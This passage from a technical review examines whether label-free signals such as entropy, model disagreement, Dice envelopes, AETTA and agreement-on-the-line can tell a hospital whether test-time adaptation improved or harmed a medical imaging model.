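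Zhang and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, fitted on 202 X-rays from the source collection. Both networks were underconfident on those images, so every fitted temperature was below 1, which lowers the entropy of every prediction but leaves the AUROC unchanged. On the new hospital's X-rays, the scaling raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. Although the study did not involve adapted models, its results suggest that a hospital can't make entropy trustworthy just by calibrating the model on source images first.

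It may be useful to check the mix of predicted classes as well as confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) links overestimates by average-confidence methods to changes in how often a detector predicts each class. Its estimator compares the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in the training data. A similar comparison would flag a medical model that had begun to label everything as background, but it would also flag a hospital that simply had sicker patients. Roschewitz and Glocker raise this objection to COT, a related estimator that relies on class frequencies staying the same. COT was off by 3.1 percentage points on one of their tissue datasets and by 9.9 on the other.

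### Letting entropy choose Tent's settings

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested entropy as a rule for choosing among adapted models. Their experiments predate much of the work above and use only everyday images. Two of the five datasets, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, contain artificially damaged images. DomainNet-126 and ImageNet-R contain drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected the same way as the original ImageNet photographs.

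They examined seven adaptation methods, one of which has no settings to tune. For each of the other six they tried at least eight combinations of settings, such as the step size, on all five datasets. That makes 30 experiments, each repeated three times. In each one, several rules picked a combination:

- The entropy rule took the one with the lowest prediction entropy.
- The consistency rule took the one whose predictions changed least when the images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered.
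- The density rule favoured models that place images with the same predicted class close together in their internal representation.
- Two further rules used accuracy on labelled source images or on a different benchmark.

For comparison, Cygert and colleagues also reported the oracle's choice and the median result, which is roughly what an arbitrary choice would give. The table shows Tent's accuracy in per cent, with ten images per batch.

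| Dataset | Source model | Tent, lowest entropy | Tent, median setting | Tent, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.55 | 5.32 | 54.46 | 60.16 |
| ImageNet-C | 17.97 | 1.52 | 28.83 | 31.37 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.71 | 8.21 | 50.32 | 52.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 11.01 | 37.55 | 38.92 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.72 | 55.82 | 58.70 | 58.89 |

On all five datasets, the setting with the lowest entropy was worse than the source model. Four of the datasets had at least one setting that improved on the source model, but choosing the lowest entropy did not select it. On the fifth, DomainNet-126, no setting of Tent helped.

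The median setting matched or beat the one chosen by entropy in 22 of the 30 experiments. It matched or beat those chosen by the consistency and density rules in 17 experiments each, so overall those two rules were hardly better than an arbitrary choice. A rule that used labels for 100 randomly chosen test images matched or beat entropy in 26 experiments.

Selecting by entropy failed mainly for methods that minimize entropy. Averaged over the five datasets, it reached 16.4% for Tent, 13.5% for EATA and 26.0% for SAR, while the oracle reached between 48% and 51%. It came within about three points of the oracle for AdaContrast and RMT, which train mainly on other objectives. It came within two points for MEMO, which does minimize entropy but returns to the source model after every image, so errors cannot accumulate. The consistency rule similarly worked badly for AdaContrast, whose training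 already rewards consistency, but fairly well for Tent.

Entropy was informative up to a point, even for methods that minimize it. Cygert and colleagues plotted accuracy against entropy for all the settings of EATA, one of these methods. As entropy fell, accuracy first rose and then gradually declined. Because there was no sharp break between the good and the degenerate settings, a hospital would struggle to choose a safe lower limit for entropy.

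Larger batches made the rule much safer for Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the accuracy of the lowest-entropy choice rose from 5.3% with 10 images per batch to 25.9% with 32, 57.9% with 64 and 66.1% with 128, compared with 67.6% for the oracle at 128. For EATA, it was 44.5% at 128, well below the source model. Guha Majumdar and Saha also point out that memory and time limits often determine the batch size, so large batches are not always possible.

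When Cygert and colleagues ran Tent through the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, its accuracy with the lowest-entropy settings fell further, to 1.9%. Accuracy with the oracle's settings stayed at 60.4%, so some settings still worked over the longer run. Guha Majumdar and Saha likewise saw no collapse when they ran Tent over 256 consecutive batches of damaged photographs without resetting it. Collapse is therefore avoidable, but choosing the lowest entropy among many settings will tend to select a collapsed model if there is one.

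A hospital choosing between one recalibrated model and its source model has fewer chances to be misled by entropy. Cygert and colleagues tested a different choice, between settings of the same adaptation method, and none of the methods they studied was plain recalibration.

### Weighting several versions of the model

Entropy did help on medical images in InTEnt, Dong and colleagues' method for adapting a segmentation network to a single scan. InTEnt runs six versions of the network: one with the source statistics, one with the scan's own statistics, and four with mixes of the two. It then averages their predictions, giving more weight to versions with lower entropy. None of the versions was trained to reduce its entropy, so this use avoids the problem with Tent.

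Background pixels usually dominate the entropy of a whole image. InTEnt therefore computes entropy separately for the pixels marked as foreground and as background, and weights the two equally. In the invented lesion example, this would make the uncertain lesion pixels count for much more than 1%. This weighting does not protect against an empty mask, because an empty mask has no foreground pixels.

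Dong and colleagues compared several ways of combining the six versions on spinal cord MRI, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The figures are averages over networks trained at ten sites.

| Rule | Mean Dice |
|---|---|
| Source statistics only | 0.640 |
| Full replacement | 0.688 |
| Fixed mix, 40% source and 60% new | 0.712 |
| Equal average of all six versions | 0.714 |
| Average weighted by entropy | 0.715 |
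| Average weighted by balanced entropy (InTEnt) | 0.717 |
| Version with the lowest entropy only | 0.694 |

InTEnt gained 0.077 over the source model, but an equal average of the six versions gained 0.074 without using entropy. Using entropy to pick a single version gave a lower mean than any of the averages. Dong and colleagues attribute the small differences between the weighting schemes to the relation between entropy and correctness, which is unstable when measured on only one scan.

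The lowest-entropy version beat the source model for nine of the ten training sites, but this is weak evidence for entropy as a check, because the fixed 40% mix also did so and its mean was 0.018 higher. The exception in both cases was the network from the second spinal cord site, whose Dice fell by 0.035 with the lowest-entropy version and by 0.032 with the fixed mix. Checking entropy therefore did not reveal the one case where adaptation made the model worse.

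One of Dong and colleagues' example scans suggests how this can happen. With a roughly even mix of statistics, the network outlined the spinal cord's grey matter almost perfectly. As the scan's own statistics came to dominate the mix, the network became overconfident and marked tissue outside the grey matter, much like the overgrown mask in the invented example.

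## What does the difference between adapted and unadapted outputs prove?

Entropy describes each model separately. A hospital can also run both models on the same scans and compare their outputs case by case. This comparison needs no labels and can prove a few things, including a limit on how much accuracy can have changed. It doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

### How far accuracy can move

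Suppose the source and adapted models sort 200 scans into diseased and healthy, and they disagree on 24. On the other 176 they are right or wrong together, so those scans cannot create a difference in accuracy. On each of the 24, exactly one model is right. If the adapted model is right on k of them, its accuracy minus the source model's is

(k − (24 − k)) / 200 = (2k − 24) / 200

The adapted model is 12 points better if k is 24, 12 points worse if k is 0, and equally accurate if k is 12. In general, accuracy can change by at most the share of cases on which the two models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) relates error rates to disagreement through the triangle inequality. The three points are the two sets of predictions and the true labels, and the distance between any two is the share of cases on which they differ. With more than two classes, the models can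 disagree about a scan and both be wrong, and those disagreements don't change accuracy.

The 12-point limit holds for these 200 scans. If they are a random sample of the hospital's patients, the disagreement rate among all patients could plausibly be as high as 17%, which would raise the limit to 17 points.

A low disagreement rate therefore proves that accuracy has barely changed. It does not prove that either model is good. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that two imperfect models can agree on every case. A low rate also does not limit the change in AUROC, since two models can make the same yes-or-no decisions and still rank the patients differently. A high rate proves that there are errors, because the two models' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. With 12% disagreement, at least one model is wrong on 6% of the scans or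 more.

The direction of the disagreements adds some information. Suppose all 24 disagreements are scans that the source model calls diseased and the adapted model calls healthy. The adapted model then detects no additional disease and produces no additional false alarms. If the hospital also knows that only 8 of the 200 patients are ill, at most 8 of the 24 changes are wrong, so accuracy rises by at least (16 − 8)/200, or 4 points. The hospital can tell that accuracy rose only because it knew how rare the disease was, and the adapted model could still be missing all eight ill patients.

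### Why unlabelled scans leave the sign open

Two hospitals could have identical scans but different true diagnoses, because a scan seldom determines the diagnosis completely. The adapted model could be right on all 24 scans where the models disagree at one hospital, and the source model could be right on all 24 at the other. Each model would give the same outputs at both hospitals, so entropy, disagreement and every other label-free signal would also be the same. No rule based on those signals could choose the right model at both. An expert could determine which model is right by labelling those 24 scans, but more unlabelled scans would not help.

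In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) give an example with three kinds of image and two possible worlds.

| Kind of image | Share of images | Source model | Adapted model | Truly positive in world A | Truly positive in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Positive | Negative | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | Negative | Positive | 67.5% | 31.5% |
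| 3 | 30% | Negative | Negative | 18.75% | 6.25% |

Adaptation lowers the error rate from 56% to 25% in world A and raises it from 21% to 53% in world B. If the two worlds are equally likely, every selection rule picks the worse model at least half the time, however many images it sees. Jhawar and Wang show that when the evidence differs between the worlds, the chance of a wrong choice is still at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the evidence's distributions in the two worlds. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.2, even the best rule is wrong at least 40% of the time.

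Jhawar and Wang also analyse a simple version of recalibration. A model reads a single measurement, which averages 2 in positive cases and −2 in negative ones with a standard deviation of 1, and it calls everything above 0 positive. Recentring moves this threshold to the average of the new scans. Suppose that average is 1. If the new scanner has added 1 to every measurement, their formulas show recentring cutting the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If the scanner is the same but 75% of the patients are positive instead of half, recentring raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The average is the same in both cases, but a histogram could distinguish them, because a scanner shift moves both peaks while a change in the patient mix alters only the heights of the peaks. More detailed unlabelled evidence can therefore sometimes show whether to recentre, provided the hospital knows that these are the only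 two possibilities.

If the hospital knows that only the scanner changed, it can use the size of the shift to decide whether to recentre. Recentring then helps once the shift exceeds roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where the class averages are ±μ, σ is the standard deviation within each class and n is the number of scans in the new average. In the example, this threshold is 0.45 with 25 scans and 0.22 with 100. Below the threshold, sampling error in the new average reduces accuracy more than the shift does.

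The best choice can also depend on the order in which images arrive. Jhawar and Wang compared the source model with recalibration, Tent and two other methods on everyday images. They presented each set of images twice, once in random order and once with related images together. The best of the five options differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. A summary that ignores order is the same for both presentations, so it cannot be used to detect this change. A selector given 11 numbers about how the source model's outputs drift over time chose the best option in 93% of 90 DomainNet settings, against 46% for always keeping the source model. But it had learned from other settings with known outcomes, and order-based selection lost its advantage on CIFAR-100-C when the deployments varied at random.

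### Assumptions that would settle it

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the ATC estimator, gives the general impossibility result. Even if a hospital knew the labelled source data perfectly and the exact distribution of its own scans, it could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions allowed just one possible probability of disease for each image.

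The proof is by construction. If two different sets of disease probabilities both fit what the hospital knows, they must differ on some images. A classifier could predict "healthy" wherever the first set gives the higher chance of disease and "diseased" wherever it gives the lower one. Its error rate would be higher under the first set than under the second. An estimator that has only the hospital's information would give the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

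Garg and colleagues discuss two common assumptions that escape this result:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but a given image still carries the same probability of disease. Every kind of image at the new site must also occur in the source data. The hospital can then estimate accuracy from labelled source images, weighting each by how much more common it is at the new site.
- Under label shift, the proportion of patients with each disease changes, but each disease still produces the same distribution of images. The weights then depend on how much more common each disease has become, which the hospital can estimate from its unlabelled scans.

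The same data can favor different models depending on which of these assumptions is used. In an invented example, half the patients at the source hospital have a disease, and a certain shadow appears on the scans of 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients. At the new hospital, the shadow appears on 74% of scans. The source model calls a scan diseased if it shows the shadow, and the adapted model calls every scan diseased.

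| Assumption | Patients with the disease | Source model's error | Adapted model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 64% | 20% | 36% |
| Label shift | 90% | 20% | 10% |

A hospital that assumes covariate shift should keep the source model, and one that assumes label shift should replace it. The hospital can't tell from the unlabelled scans which assumption is correct.

Moving a model to a new hospital can easily violate both the label shift and covariate shift assumptions. A different scanner makes the same disease look different, which violates label shift, and it can produce images that never occur in the source data, which violates covariate shift. A change in how common the disease is also violates covariate shift, because it changes the probability of disease for a given image. Garg and colleagues extend both assumptions to a summary of the image that contains everything relevant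 to the label. A network's normalized activations might be such a summary, but confirming this would again require labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, rely on a different assumption. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the model on source images and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. For a model h and a critic h′, their bound is

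error_new(h) ≤ error_source(h) + disagreement_new(h, h′) − disagreement_source(h, h′) + s

where s allows for sampling error. The bound holds, with a chosen level of confidence, if the critic achieves at least as large a gap between the two disagreement rates as the true labels would. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it held almost without exception on a range of non-medical images, including for models adapted with unlabelled data. *ODD* (2025) refines the bound by taking account of where source and new images overlap. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines flaws in the losses that train the critic. These flaws matter because a poorly trained critic achieves too small a gap, which can make the bound too low.

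Upper limits on the two models' error rates can sometimes show which model is better when combined with the rate at which the models disagree, but not on their own. The two error rates add up to at least the disagreement rate. If the adapted model's error rate is below half the disagreement rate, the source model's must be above half, so the adapted model is better. With 12% disagreement, the hospital would have to show that the adapted model errs on fewer than 6% of scans. With 1,000 labelled source scans and 200 new ones, the sampling term s alone is 11.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the method could not prove that the adapted model is better.

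It is also possible simply to assume that the adapted model is closer to the truth. Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, start from the inequality

error(source) ≤ disagreement(source, adapted) + error(adapted)

If the adapted model makes few errors, its disagreement with the source model is roughly the source model's error rate. Lee and colleagues recognize that the adapted model will make some errors, and they compensate by also testing slightly altered versions of each image. They want to estimate the source model's accuracy, which is reasonable after a successful adaptation. But for a hospital that wants to know whether the adaptation succeeded, the argument is circular because it assumes the adapted model makes few errors. The inequality also holds with the models swapped, so 12% disagreement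 could equally be the error rate of a damaged adapted model.

### The worst case for a mask

In segmentation, the disagreement bound applies to the share of correctly classified pixels, but not to Dice, which depends on the sizes of the masks. Verma (2026) derives the corresponding limit for Dice in *Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection*. The limit requires three counts from each image: a, the number of pixels in the source model's mask; b, the number in the adapted model's mask; and c, the number in both. The adapted model has therefore removed a − c pixels from the source mask and added b − c.

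The envelope is the largest possible fall in Dice from replacing the source mask with the adapted mask, over every reference mask that an expert could conceivably draw:

envelope = max over Y of [Dice(source mask, Y) − Dice(adapted mask, Y)]

Here Y is the unknown reference mask, and the envelope is zero if the source and adapted masks are identical. Trying every possible Y is infeasible, but Verma proves that a worst one always lies inside the source mask. It includes every removed pixel, because a removed pixel that belongs to the reference counts as a hit only for the source mask. It includes no added pixels, because those would count as hits only for the adapted mask. If the adapted mask is smaller than the source mask, the worst reference consists of exactly the removed pixels. Otherwise it may also include some shared pixels, and checking at most four sizes finds the maximum.

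If a = b = 100 and c = 90, the adapted model has removed ten pixels and added ten. The Dice score between the two masks is 180/200, or 0.9, but switching to the adapted mask can lower the Dice score against the reference by more than 0.1. The table gives the results for four reference masks.

| Reference mask | Source model, Dice | Adapted model, Dice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source mask | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
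| Only the ten removed pixels | 0.182 | 0.00 | −0.182 |
| The adapted mask | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| Only the ten added pixels | 0.00 | 0.182 | +0.182 |

The largest possible loss and the largest possible gain are both 0.182. As with classifiers, the comparison limits the size of the change but doesn't show whether it is a gain or a loss. A hospital that recorded only the Dice score of 0.9 between the masks could guarantee only that the loss is at most 0.31, using Verma's general bound.

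Removing pixels can do more harm than adding the same number. If the adapted model removes a fraction u of the source mask and adds nothing, the largest possible loss is 2u/(1 + u), which occurs when the removed pixels were the entire lesion and the rest of the mask was a false alarm. If it adds the same fraction and removes nothing, the largest possible loss is u/(2 + u), which occurs when the source mask was already perfect. For a tenth of the mask, these losses are 0.182 and 0.048.

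Some worst cases are anatomically unlikely. If the adapted model trims a thin rim from a large mask, the true lesion is very unlikely to be the rim alone. But if it deletes a small separate spot, that spot may well have been the only real lesion. The envelope does not distinguish between the two deletions.

To use the envelope as a check, a hospital chooses a budget, the largest fall in Dice it will tolerate on any image. It accepts the adapted mask if the envelope is within the budget and otherwise uses the source mask. The returned mask's Dice can't be lower than the source mask's by more than the budget, whatever the reference is. This guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities or assumptions about the patients. The average envelope over all of a site's scans is also an upper bound on how much mean Dice could fall if the adapted model replaced the source model entirely.

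The budget cannot be zero. The source mask might have been perfect, so a rule that tolerates no loss must reject every change. Even a budget of 0.01 is strict. For a source mask of 1,000 pixels, it allows the adapted model to remove 5 pixels or add 20. If the source mask is empty, the check rejects any adapted mask that marks something, because the image might contain no lesion. Adaptation therefore cannot recover a lesion that the source model missed completely.

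### What the check prevented and what it cost

Verma tested the rule in 17,808 evaluations, using images from two colonoscopy collections with outlined polyps, ClinicDB and Kvasir-SEG, and a set of aerial photographs of buildings. Most images had artificial changes in brightness, contrast, noise or blur. For networks trained on ClinicDB, Kvasir-SEG was also a real change of dataset. The study is a single-author preprint and covers only one small network design, with about 316,000 parameters, trained three times for each task. Many evaluations reuse the same image, and the 2,418 on ClinicDB come from only 62 images.

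The main adaptation method took a single Tent-style step on each image, starting from the source model each time. Unlike Tent, it kept the stored means and variances, so it did no recalibration. Verma compared three policies: always accepting the update, accepting it based on a simpler proxy, and applying the exact envelope with a budget of 0.01, or one Dice point. The proxy policy accepted an update if it made predictions for the image and its horizontal flip more consistent and changed the marked share of the image by no more than five percentage points.

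| Images and policy | Mean change, Dice points | Updates accepted | Losses of more than one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicDB, always update | +2.47 | 2,418 (100%) | 507 |
| ClinicDB, flip and area proxy | +0.39 | 625 (25.9%) | 98 |
| ClinicDB, exact envelope | 0.00 | 692 (28.6%) | 0 |
| Kvasir-SEG, always update | +2.50 | 15,000 (100%) | 2,224 |
| Kvasir-SEG, flip and area proxy | +0.36 | about 3,170 (21.2%) | 237 |
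| Kvasir-SEG, exact envelope | 0.00 | about 2,090 (14.0%) | 0 |

The update raised the average score on both polyp collections, but it lowered the score by more than one point in 21% of the ClinicDB evaluations and 15% of the Kvasir-SEG evaluations. The worst single losses were 53 and 49 points. On the aerial photographs, it raised the average by 1.6 points and never lowered a score by more than one point.

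Of the updates the proxy accepted, 16% on ClinicDB and 7.5% on Kvasir-SEG still lowered the score by more than one point. Accepting the same number of updates at random would have left about 131 and 470 such losses, compared with the proxy's 98 and 237. But random acceptance would also have produced larger average gains, about 0.64 and 0.53 points, so the proxy avoided some harm partly by rejecting useful updates. Neither of its conditions establishes that a mask is in the right place. A mask can be wrong in the same way in both the original and the flipped image, and a polyp that covers 4% of the image can disappear from the mask without breaking the area limit.

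The exact envelope prevented every loss of more than one point, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do, but it also removed almost all the benefit. It retained 0.51% of the available gain on ClinicDB, 0.34% on Kvasir-SEG and 0.78% on the aerial photographs. On the two polyp collections, it rejected 8,582 updates that would have raised Dice by more than a tenth of a point. Many of the updates it accepted did not change the mask.

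Verma also tried accepting part of an update by mixing the two models' raw scores, using the largest share of the adapted model that stayed within the budget. This allowed more small changes, altering about half of the polyp masks, but did not recover the gain. The mean moved by only −0.02 points on ClinicDB and +0.03 on Kvasir-SEG.

The exact envelope gave up the largest gains by rejecting the updates closest to recalibration. Verma tested versions of Tent, EATA and SAR that recomputed the normalization statistics on each image. All three raised mean Dice by about 10.5 points on ClinicDB, 7.5 on Kvasir-SEG and 18.6 on the aerial photographs. Recomputing the statistics alone produced almost exactly the same gains, so the entropy-based adjustments contributed practically nothing. The source models were weak on these images, with mean Dice scores of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.35, and recalibration had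 also helped several weak models in Gu and colleagues' transfers. The exact envelope rejected all three methods' updates because they changed the masks too much for a one-point guarantee, even though they helped on average.

In a further analysis, Verma supplied the check with information about whether each image contained anything to outline. This removes the worst case for an empty source mask, so the check could accept a non-empty adapted mask in its place. With Tent, the mean gain after the check rose from zero to 5.9 points on ClinicDB and 1.5 on Kvasir-SEG, although only 11.5% and 4.3% of the masks changed, respectively. The information came from the expert labels, and every test image did contain something to outline. In routine colonoscopy, many frames show no polyp, and wrongly indicating that one is present could allow a false polyp to replace a correct empty mask, losing almost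 the entire Dice score.

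## Can agreement among several predictions estimate accuracy after adaptation?

Comparing the source model's outputs with the adapted model's shows how much accuracy could have changed, but not whether it rose or fell. A hospital could tell which if it could estimate each model's error rate. Some methods collect several predictions for each scan, from separately trained networks or altered copies of one network, and use the rate at which they disagree as the estimate.

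### When networks disagree as often as they err

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights. Two networks that each err on 34% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 68% of them. On CIFAR-10, the undamaged version of CIFAR-10-C, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the images. Networks trained on separate halves of the data had an average error of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

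With two classes, the reason takes a few lines. Let q be the share of networks, among all those the training procedure could produce, that label a given scan diseased. Two networks picked at random disagree if one says diseased and the other healthy:

disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now take all the scans with the same q, and suppose that a fraction q of them really do show disease. A random network misses a diseased scan with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm on a healthy one with probability q:

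error = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If 80% of the networks label a scan diseased, the disagreement and error rates are both 32%. The two rates are equal whatever fraction q of the networks label a scan diseased, so they are equal over the whole set of scans. This assumes that a scan labeled diseased by a fraction q of the networks is diseased with probability q. The group of networks must meet this calibration condition, but individual networks need not be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes and show that disagreement and error can't differ by more than the group's calibration error.

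Shared mistakes violate the condition. In an invented set of 100 scans, all networks agree on 80 and split evenly on the other 20, half of which show disease. Two random networks disagree on 10 scans. If the unanimous predictions are all correct, each network also gets about 10 scans wrong, so the disagreement rate matches the error rate. If an artefact from a new scanner instead makes every network misread 15 of the 80, the error rate rises to 25% but the disagreement rate stays at 10%.

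Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because calibration has to hold on the new images and checking that requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate that the group's own probabilities predict. With two classes, it rises and falls with the entropy of those probabilities, so it misses confident mistakes just as entropy does.

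In their experiments with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as disagreement rose, and was worse still on a shifted set of photographs. Error still increased almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement remained somewhat useful even where the theory no longer explained the relationship. Jiang and colleagues had similarly mixed results when they moved pre-trained networks between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Disagreement roughly matched error for most pairings, but not from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches or sketches to photographs.

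Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to make a group of networks disagree where the original model is wrong. They train the group on the labelled source data and mark the new images on which it disagrees with the model. They give those images substitute labels, add them to the training data for a new group, and repeat. The accuracy estimate is the share of images left unmarked. It is accurate if the group rarely errs where the model is right, and is either right or divided where the model is wrong. An artefact that misleads every network in the same way violates the second condition.

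### AETTA

A hospital that receives one model can't train others like it. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, replace the separately trained networks with dropout copies of the adapted model. For each batch of images, the method works as follows:

1. The adapted model predicts a class for every image.
2. Ten copies predict again, each with a different random part of its intermediate outputs switched off.
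3. The disagreement rate is the share of the copies' predictions that differ from the adapted model's.
4. AETTA averages the class probabilities over all copies and images and computes the entropy E of that average.
5. It multiplies the disagreement rate by a correction, which gives

estimated error = (E / E_max)^(−3) × disagreement rate

E_max is the entropy when every class has the same average probability. Finally, AETTA smooths the estimates from one batch to the next.

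The correction is meant for collapsed models. When Tent failed on CIFAR-100-C, the model became overconfident and put most images into a few classes. Its dropout copies did the same, so they disagreed far less often than they erred. When the average prediction is concentrated in a few classes, E falls, which raises the estimated error.

AETTA's correction assumes that the true classes are about equally common, which is rarely so in medicine. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are ill. The source model labels 10% of scans diseased, its average predicted probability of disease is also 10%, and its copies disagree with it 5% of the time. The entropy of the average prediction is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so the correction multiplies the disagreement by 9.7, giving an estimated error of 48%. Now suppose the adapted model labels 20% of scans diseased, its average predicted probability is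 also 20%, and its copies still disagree with it 5% of the time. The multiplier is then only 2.7 and the estimated error is 13%. AETTA would strongly favour the adapted model, although at least 10% of all scans are now false alarms.

Segmentation would make this worse. If AETTA treated each pixel as a separate image and the average lesion probability were 1%, the multiplier would be about 1,900. The correction also has no effect on a collapsed model whose copies never disagree, because it multiplies a disagreement rate of zero.

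### How accurate the estimates were

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at the highest corruption level, using a ResNet-18 network and batches of 64. The six adaptation methods were Tent, EATA, SAR, CoTTA, RoTTA and SoTTA. CoTTA randomly restores some weights to their original values, while RoTTA and SoTTA select the images they learn from. The tests did not include plain recalibration or medical images.

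The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true batch accuracy. The first figure is for adapting to each type of damage separately, and the second is for adapting to 15 types in succession. The last column is from a separate experiment, described below.

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Change in accuracy from resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
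| Tent | 4.0 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 5.9 | 6.1 / 5.7 | +36.8 |
| EATA | 3.9 / 7.1 | 20.2 / 4.2 | 6.5 / 6.7 | +48.6 |
| SAR | 3.9 / 3.9 | 6.5 / 6.7 | 6.4 / 6.7 | −5.7 |
| CoTTA | 6.8 / 5.8 | 6.1 / 6.6 | 6.0 / 6.0 | +1.6 |
| RoTTA | 6.4 / 5.4 | 6.9 / 5.9 | 14.8 / 11.2 | −6.0 |
| SoTTA | 5.3 / 4.7 | 5.3 / 5.3 | 17.4 / 19.2 | −5.0 |

Most errors are between 4 and 7 points. Some of this is due to chance, because the accuracy of a 64-image batch typically varies by about 4 points when the expected accuracy is 80%. The large errors occur with particular combinations of method, dataset and network. On ImageNet-C with ResNet-50, a larger network, the error was still 6.1 points for Tent but 28.3 for RoTTA and 36.9 for SoTTA.

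AETTA's accuracy estimates were closest in the setting where estimates from average confidence were furthest off. When Tent adapted to successive types of damage on CIFAR-100-C, AETTA's estimate was off by 5.9 points, compared with 58.3 for average confidence.

Lee and colleagues report that AETTA was on average 19.8 points more accurate than its competitors. This compares AETTA's average error of 7.4 points with the average for all four competing methods, 27.2 points. AETTA's advantage over the best of the four was 11.0 points. That competitor, the adversarial-perturbation method of Lee, Woo and colleagues, was built for source models, not adapted ones. The worst, with an error of 45.7 points, was an improvised version of Jiang and colleagues' method. It compared the model with itself just before its latest update, so the two were far from independent. In the one setting where Lee and colleagues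 report using several separately trained networks instead, the error fell from 54.4 to 8.2 points, close to AETTA's 5.7. AETTA had the smallest error in 27 of the 36 combinations in the table.

The reset experiment is closer to the decision a hospital faces. The rule restores the original model if the last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or if an estimate falls below a floor such as 20%. This rule raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points. Resetting whenever the type of damage changed raised it by only 8.7 points, and requires information a hospital would not have.

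Nearly all of the gain came from Tent and EATA, which had been failing badly. For the other four methods, the resets lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points because they discarded useful adaptation. AETTA therefore seems able to detect a collapse, but it performs poorly on models that are working. The reset rule also compares the adapted model with its own recent past, not with the source model.

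### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach estimates accuracy from a whole collection of networks. When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on source images against their accuracy on shifted images, the points often fall on a straight line. The rate at which pairs of networks agree, plotted in the same way, often falls on nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can reveal the line's slope a and intercept b:

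Φ⁻¹(accuracy_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy_source) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Applying it stretches the scale near 0 and 1, which makes the points fit a line better. If the line fitted to the agreement rates has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.4, a network that is 95% accurate on source images should be about 82% accurate on the new ones. This method is called ALine.

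For some shifts the points scatter widely and the method fails. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adapting the networks often brings the points back onto a line. The table gives ALine's average error in percentage points of accuracy.

| Images | Source models | After recalibration | After Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
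| CIFAR-10-C | 5.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.22 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | 5.95 | 6.09 | 4.57 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 13.46 | – | 2.27 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 2.82 | – | 2.96 |

Camelyon17 is the only medical dataset here. The networks were trained on slides from three hospitals to detect whether a piece of tissue contains tumour, and the new images come from a fourth hospital. Before adaptation, the correlation was weak, with an R² (the share of variation a line explains) of 0.33 for accuracy and 0.15 for agreement. After adaptation with Tent, both R² values were 0.97.

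Kim and colleagues trace the improvement to the networks' internal representations. In a simplified setting, the line is exact if the shift only rescales the average and spread of each class. Recalibration brought the networks closer to this condition on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The cosine similarity between class averages on clean and noisy images, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, rose from 0.69 to 0.99. However, networks can fall on a straight line without regaining their accuracy. On one type of ImageNet-C damage, the adapted networks fell almost exactly on a line but were still about 40 points less accurate than on clean images.

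A hospital choosing between the source and adapted models needs good estimates for both, but the improvement applies only to the adapted model. On the tissue slides, ALine's estimates were off by about 2 percentage points for the adapted networks and 13 for the source networks. Tent had cut the average error rate there from 34.1% to 14.4%, a difference large enough to detect despite the uncertainty, but a 5-point difference could easily be missed.

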